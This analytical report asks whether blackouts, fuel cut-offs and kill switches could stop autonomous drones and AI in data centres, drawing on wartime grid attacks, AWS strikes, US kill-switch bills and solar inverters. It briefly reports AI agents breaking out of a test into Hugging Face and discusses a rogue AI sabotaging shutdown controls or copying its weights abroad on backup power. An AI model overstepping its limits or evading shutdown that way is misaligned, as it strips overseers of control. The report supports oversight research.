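| Serbia, 1999 | about 80% of the country | weeks, by estimates at the time | unclear |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | 33–42% of peak demand in winter 2025–26 | often hours or days for customers, but damage recurs | the army has kept fighting |
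| Caracas, 2026 | most of the city | minutes for most residents, three days for some | the raid succeeded; the blackout's share is unknown |

### Do blackouts weaken armies?

Griffith had seen the effects of a blackout himself. Iraqi forces shot him down on 19 January 1991, on his third combat mission, and held him for 42 days. Most of the places where they kept or questioned him in Baghdad had no electricity, but two intelligence buildings did. One had lights, heating and a kitchen, and the other had a working lift and a generator that the guards switched on when they needed it.

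His thesis gives three reasons why armed forces barely notice a national blackout. They use little electricity, about 1% of the total in the United States at the time. They are among the first to receive whatever power the grid still supplies. They also have their own generators. Field units carry theirs with them, and those at fixed bases can be as large as 1,500 kW. One generator of that size could keep about thirty of the invented region's drone fleets charged.

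He found the same pattern in earlier wars. In June 1952 American aircraft knocked out about 90% of North Korea's power in four days and left the country dark for two weeks, but the war went on for another year. By the end of May 1967, bombing had destroyed 85% of North Vietnam's generating capacity. The war continued, and the government supplied power to its most important users from about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations.

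Griffith lists four aims planners have had for such attacks: lowering civilian morale, pressuring leaders, hampering the armed forces, and slowing war production. He considers only the last one sound, and only in a long war against a country that has to make everything itself. North Korea and North Vietnam didn't have to, because the Soviet Union and China supplied them. Griffith's exception therefore depends on much the same condition as the premise of no replacement. In other cases, he concludes, the military benefit is too small to justify the political damage from harming civilians.

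Supporters of these attacks emphasise their immediate effects. In *Decisive Force*, which the Danish Peace Academy quotes, the historian Richard G. Davis explains that losing the grid forced Iraq's air-defence network onto backup generators. The planners expected the generators' uneven output to disrupt sensitive electronics. The Pentagon's report on the war, which Griffith quotes, claims that the loss of electricity in the first few days helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks.

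Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran NATO's air war in 1999, thought the alliance had waited too long. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* that he would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade immediately.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different periods in mind. Griffith accepts that a blackout can cause temporary confusion, which is the effect Davis describes. The evidence for longer effects on armed forces is poor. A short blackout may therefore help attackers who are ready to act during it, as US forces were in Caracas, but people who are waiting for the other side to run out of power need a long one.

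In Iraq, attackers also tried to prolong the blackout by cutting off fuel for backup generators. Bombing disabled more than 90% of the country's refining capacity, but according to the Air Force survey, Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait probably had enough diesel stocked for weeks or months of combat when the ground war began. It lasted 100 hours. The survey still describes the attacks on oil as a sensible precaution, because nobody knew beforehand that the war would be so short.

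### Flying drones and building them

Ukraine is the closest case to a test of how a blackout affects drones, because its army uses them in very large numbers. But the figures from Green Deal Ukraine and DiXi Group measure only electricity, so they can't show directly whether drone flights or factory output fell.

Ukrainian drones are very unlikely to have stopped flying for lack of electricity. A deliberately high figure would be a million flights a day, each using a full 0.2 kWh battery like those in the invented region. At 85% charging efficiency, those flights would need 235 MWh a day, or about 10 MW on average. In the worst weeks of last winter, Ukraine's conventional power stations could still supply over a thousand times that, and soldiers can also charge batteries from generators.

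Events at the front support the same conclusion. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited by EMPR, believes that Ukraine's battlefield gains in 2026 pushed Russia towards its current campaign against the grid. Ukraine made those gains in the same year as the hardest winter for its electricity supply. They are weak evidence about drones in particular, since an army can gain ground for many other reasons.

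A regional blackout can't stop machines that charge or refuel outside the region. For example, the Russian drones that attack Ukraine's power stations take off from territory that Russia controls, so a blackout in Kyiv doesn't affect them.

Drone production is more vulnerable to blackouts than drone flight. A factory needs electricity for its tools, lights and heating throughout every shift, and Ukraine restricted industry's electricity supply in January 2026 and again in the autumn. It is not known how many fewer drones were built as a result. Workshops can buy generators, work when the power is on, or import more of their parts.

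Griffith's earlier cases also suggest that production suffers more. North Korea exported electricity to northeast China, which fell 23% short of the power it needed in 1952 after that year's raids. Thirty of the region's 51 important industries missed their production quotas. In North Vietnam, the loss of power forced many factories to return to hand tools. A long blackout is therefore likely to reduce the supply of new drones well before it grounds existing ones, but this helps only if drones are being lost at a high rate and nobody sends replacements.

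### What changes when the targets are machines

The attackers in these campaigns wanted to weaken armies, put pressure on governments or cover a raid, not to stop autonomous machines, and nobody measured how long a robot kept working after the power went out. Two differences make the wartime record an uncertain guide, and both suggest that machines might be easier to stop than armies.

In wartime, the people running the grid were usually on the side under attack. They repaired it and decided who received the remaining power. Suppose the invented region normally uses 1,000 MW. Its drone fleet needs an average of 49 kW, or about 0.005% of that. After a loss as severe as Iraq's, 120 MW would remain, and if the drones had first claim on it, their supply would be unaffected. The remaining power could also run the data centre, with 20 MW left over for a million people.

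If the grid company cooperated, it could cut off nearly all power without anyone having to damage equipment. It could disconnect every customer and the lines to neighbouring regions, and tell its repair crews to stay at home.

Armies also have soldiers to refuel generators, swap batteries and lay cables. A fleet of drones without human helpers would need machines for all of this, and few of today's drones can change their own batteries. If people maintain the chargers, willingly or because they don't know what they are charging, the fleet no longer has this weakness, and past wartime attacks on power grids are a better guide to what a blackout would do.

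Neither difference solves the problem of duration. The dormant drone described earlier can wait six months with only a timer running. Among these cases, only Iraq and Ukraine were short of power for anything like that long, but Iraq had restored part of its supply within four months, and Ukraine's grid has kept working despite the shortages. Part of the supply would be enough for the drones. If the grid company left on a single hospital drawing 500 kW, that connection would carry ten times the power the whole fleet needed, so someone would have to make sure no drone could charge from it.

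## Cutting power to data centres

The 500 kW hospital connection that could keep the invented region's drones charged would supply only 0.5% of the 100 MW that the data centre draws. A building that uses that much power is also easy to find. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, describes data centres as massive and hard to hide. If the premise of reach holds for any autonomous machine, it should hold for software in a data centre. But after finding the building, people still have to deal with its backup supplies, and the same software may be running in other buildings.

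### After the grid fails

When the grid supply to a data centre fails, batteries in its uninterruptible power supply take over almost instantly. The batteries usually last only a few minutes, but diesel generators start and take over the load in less time than that. The generators have to power the cooling as well as the servers, and they run until their fuel runs out.

Fuel reserves vary by site but commonly last a day or two at full load. Large generators get about 4 kWh from a litre of diesel, more than the small ones assumed earlier, so the region's data centre would need 20 road tankers a day instead of 24. A two-day reserve would be 1.2 million litres. In a regional blackout, the data centre would compete with hospitals and waterworks for those tankers.

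| Source of power | How long it lasts at full load | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | about 5 minutes | they run flat |
| Diesel already on site | one or two days | the tanks run dry |
| Diesel deliveries | as long as 20 tankers a day arrive | blocked roads, empty depots or worn-out generators |
| On-site gas generation | as long as the pipeline supplies gas | the supplier cuts the site off, or the pressure falls |

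These times assume that the operator keeps every server running, but it could shut most of them down. By the endurance formula, enough diesel to run the whole data centre for one day would run a single eight-GPU server for almost 19 years. The diesel would spoil long before then, and the server would need a much smaller generator and some cooling, but even 1% of that fuel could run it for 69 days. Nearly empty tanks can therefore still hold enough fuel to run one copy of a model for weeks, so people who want to be sure it has stopped need to drain the tanks or lock the generators.

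The backup batteries matter for the same reason. Batteries that can run a 100 MW data centre for five minutes must hold at least 8.3 MWh. If the operator shut the servers down before the batteries drained, the remaining charge could supply the region's thousand drones for a week.

### Data centres with their own gas supply

A new grid connection can take years, so some AI companies generate electricity on site from natural gas. They burn the gas in turbines or convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction in fuel cells. xAI, for example, ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines. A regional blackout might not interrupt a site like this.

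A data centre that generates its own power from gas depends on a pipeline instead of the grid. At 40% efficiency, the region's data centre would need 6,000 MWh of gas a day, or roughly 600,000 cubic metres at atmospheric pressure. That would fill a cube 84 metres on each side, so operators don't store gas the way they store diesel. They draw it from the pipeline as they use it, and the turbines soon stop if the pipeline company disconnects the site.

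Cutting off the gas to a data centre that generates its own power, unlike a blackout, leaves homes and hospitals with electricity. It is therefore easier to argue that the benefit outweighs the harm than it would be for a data centre that shares its supply with a city.

Some sites, however, have more than one source of power. An operator can keep its grid connection, store gas as a liquid, which takes up about a six-hundredth of the space, or buy turbines that also burn diesel. Anyone cutting off a site with gas, grid power and diesel tanks has to stop all three, probably through several companies that answer to different regulators.

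A blackout can also reduce the gas supply, since some pipeline and production equipment runs on electricity. This happened in Texas in February 2021, when power cuts stopped gas equipment and the lack of gas then stopped power stations. The effect is unreliable, because many pipeline compressors burn gas from the pipeline itself.

### When an operator switches off its own site

The company that runs a data centre has the best chance of stopping it. Its staff have the keys and the wiring diagrams, and can save their data first. Backup systems respond to a deliberate cut as they would to a fault, so if staff disconnect the grid first, the generators start. Staff have to disable the automatic start before disconnecting the grid and the batteries, so that the generators stay off however much fuel they have.

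It is unclear how many companies have practised this, but many have not prepared even the software equivalent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Most of these organisations presumably use AI rather than run large data centres, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how prepared data centre operators are.

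### Checking that a site is off

An operator may have to prove that it has switched off a data centre, for example to a government that ordered the shutdown or to a rival country that agreed to do the same. Observers outside the site can easily misjudge whether the power is off. During the 1991 bombing of Iraq, American planners took days to work out how much of the country's grid was down, even with aircraft overhead. Inspectors inside a building can judge this much more reliably.

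*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's use of AI chips. In the simplest method, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The country being inspected must agree to let them in.

The two researchers doubt that electricity readings could show what a working chip is doing if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it. Checking that a site is unplugged is much simpler, because inspectors only have to establish whether it is drawing any power. They could watch staff disconnect every supply, seal the switches, and fit their own meters to the grid and gas connections. They could also measure the fuel in the tanks and check later whether the level had dropped. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into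 heat, so a thermal camera pointed at the cooling equipment would provide a further check.

The meters have to read very close to zero. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly train a large model together. 5,000 chips in eight-GPU servers draw about 9 MW. The region's data centre could cut its consumption by 90% and still run that many, with 1 MW left for cooling.

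A reading of zero isn't enough either, because the building would also use no electricity if somebody had moved the chips out. This is one reason to recount the chips on every visit, and it fits Scher and Thiergart's view that monitoring should concentrate more on chips than on buildings. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch, while secret data centres may be hard to detect.

They also discuss chips whose location could be checked remotely by how quickly they respond to servers in known places. This would do little for an unplugged site, because a chip that doesn't respond might still be there without power, or somebody might have taken it away and kept it off the internet.

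### What governments could order

Several American proposals from 2026 would let governments stop AI systems or study how to do it. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

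The bill would cover any company that offers an AI system to others, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these. Such incidents include sabotage of an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

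Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to the servers. The department would then have to verify that the company had complied, through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic check. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (its learned parameters) so that the shutdown could be reversed. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

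The bill never mentions electricity, and it doesn't define "shut down". A company could comply either by cutting the power to its servers or by stopping the software. The text comes closest to physical control where it mentions throttling "compute allocation", the amount of computing a system may use. A firm that only supplied the building and its electricity would probably fall outside the bill.

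This leaves a gap in the first case the bill lists, where an AI system has sabotaged the controls for shutting it down. An order to use those controls may fail. Disconnecting the electricity would still work, provided the system could not operate the switches too. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a manual disconnect and regular tests of it. The main objection is that one building may serve banks and hospitals as well as an AI company, and the bill requires the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Separate switches for the AI servers would reduce this risk, but adding them to existing buildings would be expensive.

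The bill might not apply to an incident like the one that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The breach arguably falls outside the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is testing in a controlled environment, because the agents had left that environment. But it could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

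Officials may also be unable to act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal requirement as the most they need to do and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed would apply even more strongly to an order to cut power, which would take effect only after the site's backup had run out or staff had disabled it.

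On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will join the House leadership. However, President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties, but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

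Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says his would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which its developers would decide when to use. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected because an open-ended rule might cover search engines and medical software. He offered a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused. Tom Kean Jr, another Republican, introduced the House bill on 24 September. Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Both sponsors publicly describe their bills in terms of keeping control of AI systems and don't mention the electricity supply.

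California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that sets up a panel of experts to write an AI safety guide. The Indian Express reports that the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI and study ways to implement one. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made such switches compulsory. The panel could recommend a physical disconnect, but being told to study kill switches doesn't give anyone the authority to use one.

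The agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September doesn't provide that authority either. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

None of these measures applies to the power supply, so US officials still have no quick and legal way to cut power to someone else's data centre, as Colgan and colleagues concluded. Electricity contracts offer one possible model for changing this. To protect the grid when demand is high, Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners in Quebec reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The terms would have to be stricter to stop AI. At 5%, the region's data centre could still draw 5 MW, enough for about 340 eight-GPU servers before cooling, and a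 customer with generators could make up the rest.

A government can also stop an AI service without cutting its power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off its servers, and it would not have stopped a model that was already acting on its own.

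### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

An enemy doesn't need the operator's cooperation or a law to cut a data centre's power. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry adviser cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

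AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and network connections, but lie within 100 km of one another. A region should survive the loss of any one zone. The UAE region lost two of its three zones in the strikes, and the Bahrain region lost one. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption. AWS told customers to move their work to other parts of the world and to direct internet traffic away from both countries.

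The damage seemed limited at first, and by the Tuesday evening AWS reported progress at the UAE sites. But in April a second zone failed in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described Amazon's data centres in both countries as still offline.

Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS said in two announcements on 15 September that it could not restore data customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had survived on 1 March. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

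### Lost power and other damage

AWS said the strikes had caused structural damage and "disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure", and that water from fire suppression had caused more damage. It didn't say how much of the outage came from each, so the outage doesn't prove that an enemy can keep data centres without power for half a year.

Power loss, water and structural damage affect a data centre differently. A server that has only lost power can restart with nearly all its data. Water can ruin the electronics and the drives. Structural damage can make a building unsafe to enter or destroy the equipment inside, and rebuilding takes far longer than reconnecting a cable. Power loss alone would not normally make a whole region's data unrecoverable. AWS attributed the data loss in Bahrain to damage across several zones, which was more than its backup arrangements could withstand.

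The Bahrain outage on 1 March may be the closest case to a simple power failure, because Tom's Hardware attributes the loss of that zone to a localised power problem. But AWS also reported physical damage from the nearby explosion.

The strikes are therefore mostly examples of physical destruction, and they show little about how long a data centre would stay off if it lost only its electricity. AP notes that AWS advertises redundant power for its data centres, but the strikes show that a spare generator can't help if the damage is between it and the servers.

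Iran's military gain is also doubtful. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there, but AWS would not comment on the claim. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, although some contractors' data may have been affected. The disruption to banks and payments is much better documented than any military effect.

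### Copies in other regions

Most AWS customers had moved elsewhere before the losses in the Gulf became permanent, some by restoring backups. AWS has 39 regions around the world, so they had many places to move to. An AI company can move a model in the same way.

Backup power also gives an operator, or a rogue AI with access to its own weights, time to move the model elsewhere. The weights are a set of files, and any data centre with suitable chips and the right software can run them. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, the five minutes of battery power would be too short for a full copy, but the region's data centre could in principle send more than a hundred copies abroad in one day on its generators.

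A large service already runs the same model in several places, so usually nobody needs to send it elsewhere in an emergency. Suppose three equal sites each use 60% of their capacity. If one loses power, the other two can take over its users' requests and run at 90%, and the users may notice nothing. If each site had been using 80%, the remaining two would need 120% of their capacity, so some users would have to wait or go without, but the model would still be running.

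Stopping a model completely means cutting power to every site that runs it, and small chances of failure add up. If the model ran at ten sites and each cut had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be about 60%. Some sites would probably be in countries that refused to cooperate. Copies on laptops and phones would add far more places to search.

Cutting power to one site does more to disrupt the training of a new model. Training needs many chips that constantly exchange data. Scher and Thiergart expect the largest runs to take place in a few big data centres as long as no agreement forbids them. If one of those centres lost power, the run would stop. The developer could resume from the last saved copy of the partly trained model, but only after finding another site with enough free chips. The researchers expect that if governments banned large training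 runs, violators would spread the work over many smaller sites. Cutting power to one of them would then achieve much less.

Unlike a power cut at a single site, an order to the developer can take effect everywhere at once. Anthropic's suspension in June applied to every customer simultaneously, wherever the servers were. But it worked because Anthropic still controlled its models, which a power cut does not require.

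## Generation that does not depend on the grid

The invented region's data centre can be cut off at one building, but the region's solar homes generate their own electricity at 5,000 separate sites. Whether the premise of reach holds for these homes depends on how many small sources keep working in a blackout and how much energy the machines need from them.

### Why most rooftop solar stops in a blackout

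Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to the alternating current used by homes and the grid. Most inverters use the grid's voltage and frequency as a reference for their own output, so they switch off when the grid fails.

The law also usually requires solar systems connected to the grid to shut down during an outage. Rutgers' *Solar Islanding and Microgrid-Ready Solar PV* explains that their inverters typically must have an "anti-islanding" function, which detects the outage, disconnects the panels and shuts the inverter down. According to Solar Victoria, a government agency in Australia, this protects the home from power surges and anyone working on nearby power lines. Otherwise, a repair crew could touch a wire that a home's solar panels were keeping live.

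Solar Victoria warns that standard solar systems switch off in a blackout, with or without a battery. To run independently of the grid, a home needs a switch that disconnects it from the grid and an inverter that can set the voltage and frequency by itself. It usually also needs a battery to supply the shortfall when a cloud passes or somebody boils a kettle.

A few homes with solar panels can get some power during an outage without a battery. Green Building Advisor describes a 5 kW inverter with a special outlet that delivers up to 1,500 W while the sun is shining. At that output and 85% charging efficiency, it could recharge six of the region's drones every hour.

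Homes with full backup can also lose part of their solar output in a blackout, when they can't send the surplus to the grid. Tesla's *Solar Production Stops During Backup Test* explains that when the company's home battery is almost full, it protects itself by shutting off the solar inverter. In a long blackout, a household that uses little electricity could fill its battery by noon and waste the afternoon's sun.

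Figures for installed solar capacity therefore overstate how much solar power would remain available in a grid failure. If another 45,000 homes in the region had ordinary panels of the same size, installed rooftop capacity would be 250 MW, but only the original 25 MW would keep working when the grid failed.

The other 225 MW could still be used eventually. The panels produce direct current whenever the sun shines, and drone batteries charge on direct current. With a charger designed for solar panels, an electrician could charge batteries from an ordinary roof without using the inverter. Installed capacity is therefore a poor guide to the solar power available on the first day of a blackout, but a better one by the second month, when electricians have had time to connect such chargers.

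### What the homes could supply

The energy that the surviving homes produce is easy to estimate:

daily energy = number of homes × kilowatts of panels per home × daily yield per kilowatt

In good conditions, a kilowatt of panels yields about 4 kWh a day. The region's 5,000 homes have 5 kW of panels each, so together they produce about 100 MWh a day. This is about 85 times what the drones need, which is about 1.18 MWh a day including charging losses. The data centre needs 24 times as much as the homes produce.

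In a dark winter the yield might fall to 1 kWh per kilowatt.

| Homes still working | Output at 4 kWh per kW | Share of the drones' need | Output at 1 kWh per kW | Share of the drones' need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all) | 100 MWh a day | 85 times | 25 MWh a day | 21 times |
| 500 (10%) | 10 MWh a day | 8.5 times | 2.5 MWh a day | 2.1 times |
| 50 (1%) | 1 MWh a day | 85% | 0.25 MWh a day | 21% |

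If somebody disabled 99% of the homes, the remaining 50 could supply 85% of the electricity the drones need in good weather, enough for each drone to fly more than four times a day. In winter, those 50 homes could supply about one flight a day for each drone. Meeting the fleet's full need would take 59 homes in good weather and 236 in winter.

These figures hold only if the machines can reach the homes. A drone has to find a house with power, land there and connect to a charger, and few drones can connect without a person's help. A household that doesn't want to help can keep its sockets indoors. So the table gives the most the homes could contribute, and the real amount would depend heavily on how many residents cooperated or failed to notice.

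Residents would also want the electricity. If a household uses 10 kWh a day, it has 10 kWh to spare in good weather, and the drones would need 118 homes instead of 59. In winter the same household would use twice what its panels produce, leaving nothing for the drones. If it cut its use to 2 kWh a day, enough for lights, phones and little else, the drones would need about 390 such homes. But drones could charge in the early afternoon without taking anything from residents if the home battery was already full and the extra solar energy would otherwise be wasted.

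The same homes are much less useful to software than to drones, which can fly from house to house to recharge. One eight-GPU server needs about 350 kWh a day, as much as 18 of these homes produce in good weather. Islanded homes can't share power with each other, because the wires between them are part of the dead grid, and a single home's daily output would run the server for less than an hour and a half. To run it all day, somebody would have to bring the panels and batteries from all 18 homes to one site.

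### Disconnecting homes one by one

A government could send inspectors to disconnect the homes. If a team of two could visit 20 homes a day, 50 teams could visit all 5,000 in five days. This would be a modest effort compared with blacking out a region of a million people. Inspectors could find the homes from the air, since rooftop panels are visible, or from the grid company, which would probably have a list of homes with a solar connection.

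Inspectors would have to disconnect nearly every home, because even a few per cent of them could keep most of the drones flying in good weather. Suppose each round of inspections disconnects 90% of the homes still generating power and misses the rest because nobody answers the door, the owner refuses, or the address is wrong. The first round leaves 500 homes, which is more than enough for the drones even in winter. The second leaves 50, enough to keep most of them flying in good weather. The third leaves five, and only then is the supply less than a tenth of what the drones need. Owners could also reconnect their systems as soon as the inspectors left.

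Equipment that isn't on any list, such as a folding solar panel in a family's garage or a diesel generator in a shed, is even harder to deal with. Missing one generator could undo all this work, because it could supply the whole fleet. Controlling the fuel would be more practical, and Cuba has recently experienced something close to that.

### Cuba's generators run out of fuel

Cuba has relied for years on diesel and fuel-oil engines spread across the island. According to Cuba Study Group's *Without Power, There Is No Country*, these engines had 1,920 MW of available capacity in 2024, down from 2,265 MW in 2022. The country's large thermal power stations had only slightly more, at 1,993 MW. The engines therefore made up about half of the combined capacity, and an attacker would have had to find a great many of them to destroy that half.

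The United States stopped most of Cuba's distributed generating engines by cutting off their fuel, without having to locate any of them. It has blocked oil shipments to the island since January 2026. Diario Libre's *Cuba sufre nuevo apagón generalizado* (2026) reports that by July it had let through only one Russian tanker, carrying 100,000 tonnes. Mediafax's *Cuba, din nou în întuneric*, written after a national blackout in March, says the Cuban government confirmed that the engines had been completely shut down since January for lack of fuel.

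The exact amount of idle capacity is less certain. Power Magazine reports more than 1,400 MW, including larger generators at Mariel and Moa. A deputy minister quoted by Periódico 26, a Cuban newspaper, said the distributed engines alone accounted for over 1,100 MW. Cuban officials have an interest in blaming Washington, and the country was short of power before the blockade, in large part because of old power stations and missing spare parts. CTV News reports an average shortfall of 49.8% in 2025, against a peak demand of about 3,300 MW.

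Even so, the engines failed together because they shared a fuel source. A region with thousands of small generators has the same weakness if its fuel comes through a few ports or pipelines. The invented region's diesel generators would all eventually stop without more diesel.

The drones could hold out much longer than the generators' other users. According to Mediafax, fuel cost $9 a litre on Cuba's unofficial market in March. At that price, fuel for the region's drone fleet would cost about $3,200 a day, or roughly $3 per drone, while fuel for the data centre would cost $5.4 million a day, even with efficient generators. A blockade that shuts down a country's backup engines can still leave plenty of fuel for a drone fleet that needs only two drums a day.

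The blockade also pushed Cuba towards solar power, which doesn't need fuel. Diario Libre reports that by early 2026 the country had built 56 solar parks in little more than a year, with a combined capacity of over 1,000 MW. Solar's share of electricity rose from 3% at the end of 2024 to 10%, and the government hoped for 15% by the end of 2026. Skeptical Science's *As Cuba’s grid fails, solar power becomes a lifeline* reports that output first passed 800 MW on 10 February and reached 900 MW the next day. That is 27% of peak demand, but panels produce nothing in the evening, when people turn on their lights.

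These parks average about 18 MW each, so they are far fewer and easier to find than rooftop systems, and most solar parks need a working grid. Smaller systems have spread too. In February, Reuters' *Cubans fight blackouts with solar as US extends oil chokehold* described people fitting panels to homes, shops and vehicles, but Corporate Knights' *As darkness falls on Cuba, solar provides a lifeline* notes that most Cubans cannot afford them. The people who still have power in a long blackout may therefore be a small group with money or good connections, which would make them easier to watch but also better able to protect what they have.

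The loss of the engines has also made recovery harder, because they can help restart a dead grid. Mediafax reports that restarts without them are much slower. After the whole grid collapsed on 21 March, only about 72,000 customers in Havana, including five hospitals, had electricity again early the next morning, according to Rodriguez (2026). In July, blackouts outside the capital could last more than 70 hours.

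Sources differ on how often Cuba's grid has failed. The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) counts eight national collapses in 2026 by mid-October. Diario Libre called the collapse of 6 July the third in six months and the eighth since late 2024. Both counts can be right only if the grid collapsed five more times between then and mid-October, so The Rio Times may have included collapses from before 2026.

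Cuba is unusually easy to cut off from fuel because it is an island, it imported much of its oil, and the country blocking the shipments is a superpower 150 km away. Even so, the blockade only reduced the supply. Power stations kept burning domestic crude oil, and solar panels need no fuel.

### Ukraine and Pakistan

Fuel for Ukraine's small generators has been much harder to cut off. Ukraine imports most of its fuel, but much of it comes overland from friendly neighbours, across borders that Russia cannot close. The generators are also so numerous that if every Russian strike on the grid up to February 2026 had destroyed one of those sent by the European Union, thousands would have been left.

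Ukraine has also added batteries to its grid. In September 2025 the energy company DTEK opened six battery sites with a combined power of 200 MW and about 400 MWh of storage. That is enough energy to keep the invented region's drones flying for 11 months. But the batteries need another source of electricity to charge them, and six sites are few enough for an enemy to find.

Pakistan's solar boom more closely resembles the invented region's 5,000 homes. The country imported roughly 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, and households, farms and factories bought most of them privately because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. At 4 kWh per kilowatt a day, 17 GW would produce 68 GWh a day, nearly 58,000 times what the drone fleet needs. It is unclear how much of this capacity could run without the grid, but the share is probably higher than in countries with few outages, since many Pakistani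 buyers chose inverters that would supply power during blackouts.

Pakistan may be the hardest of these countries in which to deny machines electricity. Its solar panels are already on private roofs and need no deliveries, so a blockade would come too late. Visiting them all would take far more inspectors than visiting the region's 5,000 homes. But the panels depend on inverters, and a few companies make most of those.

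### Could the makers switch the inverters off?

In November 2024, some inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working in homes in the United States and showed an error message telling the owners to contact their dealer. A statement by EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, described concern among people who live off the grid, whose homes are the most likely to keep power during a blackout.

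Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the devices remotely and that only "a few inverters" were affected, all in the United States. It blamed a built-in check that regularly tests whether each inverter is authorised for use and displays a warning if it isn't. Deye also said its contracts with distributors prohibited sales of models without US safety certification. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters with Deye's hardware and software under its own name, said the disabled inverters were Deye-branded units sold without authorisation and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

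*Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, claims the shutdown was wider than Deye admitted and that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the shutdown depended on something the inverters received online. But the blog's account is hard to reconcile with Deye's, and nobody has published a reliable count of the inverters that stopped.

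The incident is good evidence that a manufacturer's software can remotely disable home inverters. It doesn't prove that a person at Deye sent a command, or that anyone meant harm. An automatic check might be enough to deny power, since a manufacturer could presumably change the rules so that every inverter in a region failed it.

In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by TechCentral, two unnamed sources said that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. The sources warned that the devices could let someone bypass the firewalls that power companies use to block outside access. They named no manufacturers and would not say how many devices the experts had found.

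The US Department of Energy later examined about 30 inverters. Its report, dated 20 January 2026, found "no definitive evidence" of wireless functions added for malicious purposes, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Two inverters communicated in ways their documents did not describe, but the department judged both cases unintentional and harmless. Nichola Groom of Reuters, who also saw the report, writes that the department had shared it with parts of the energy industry but not released it publicly.

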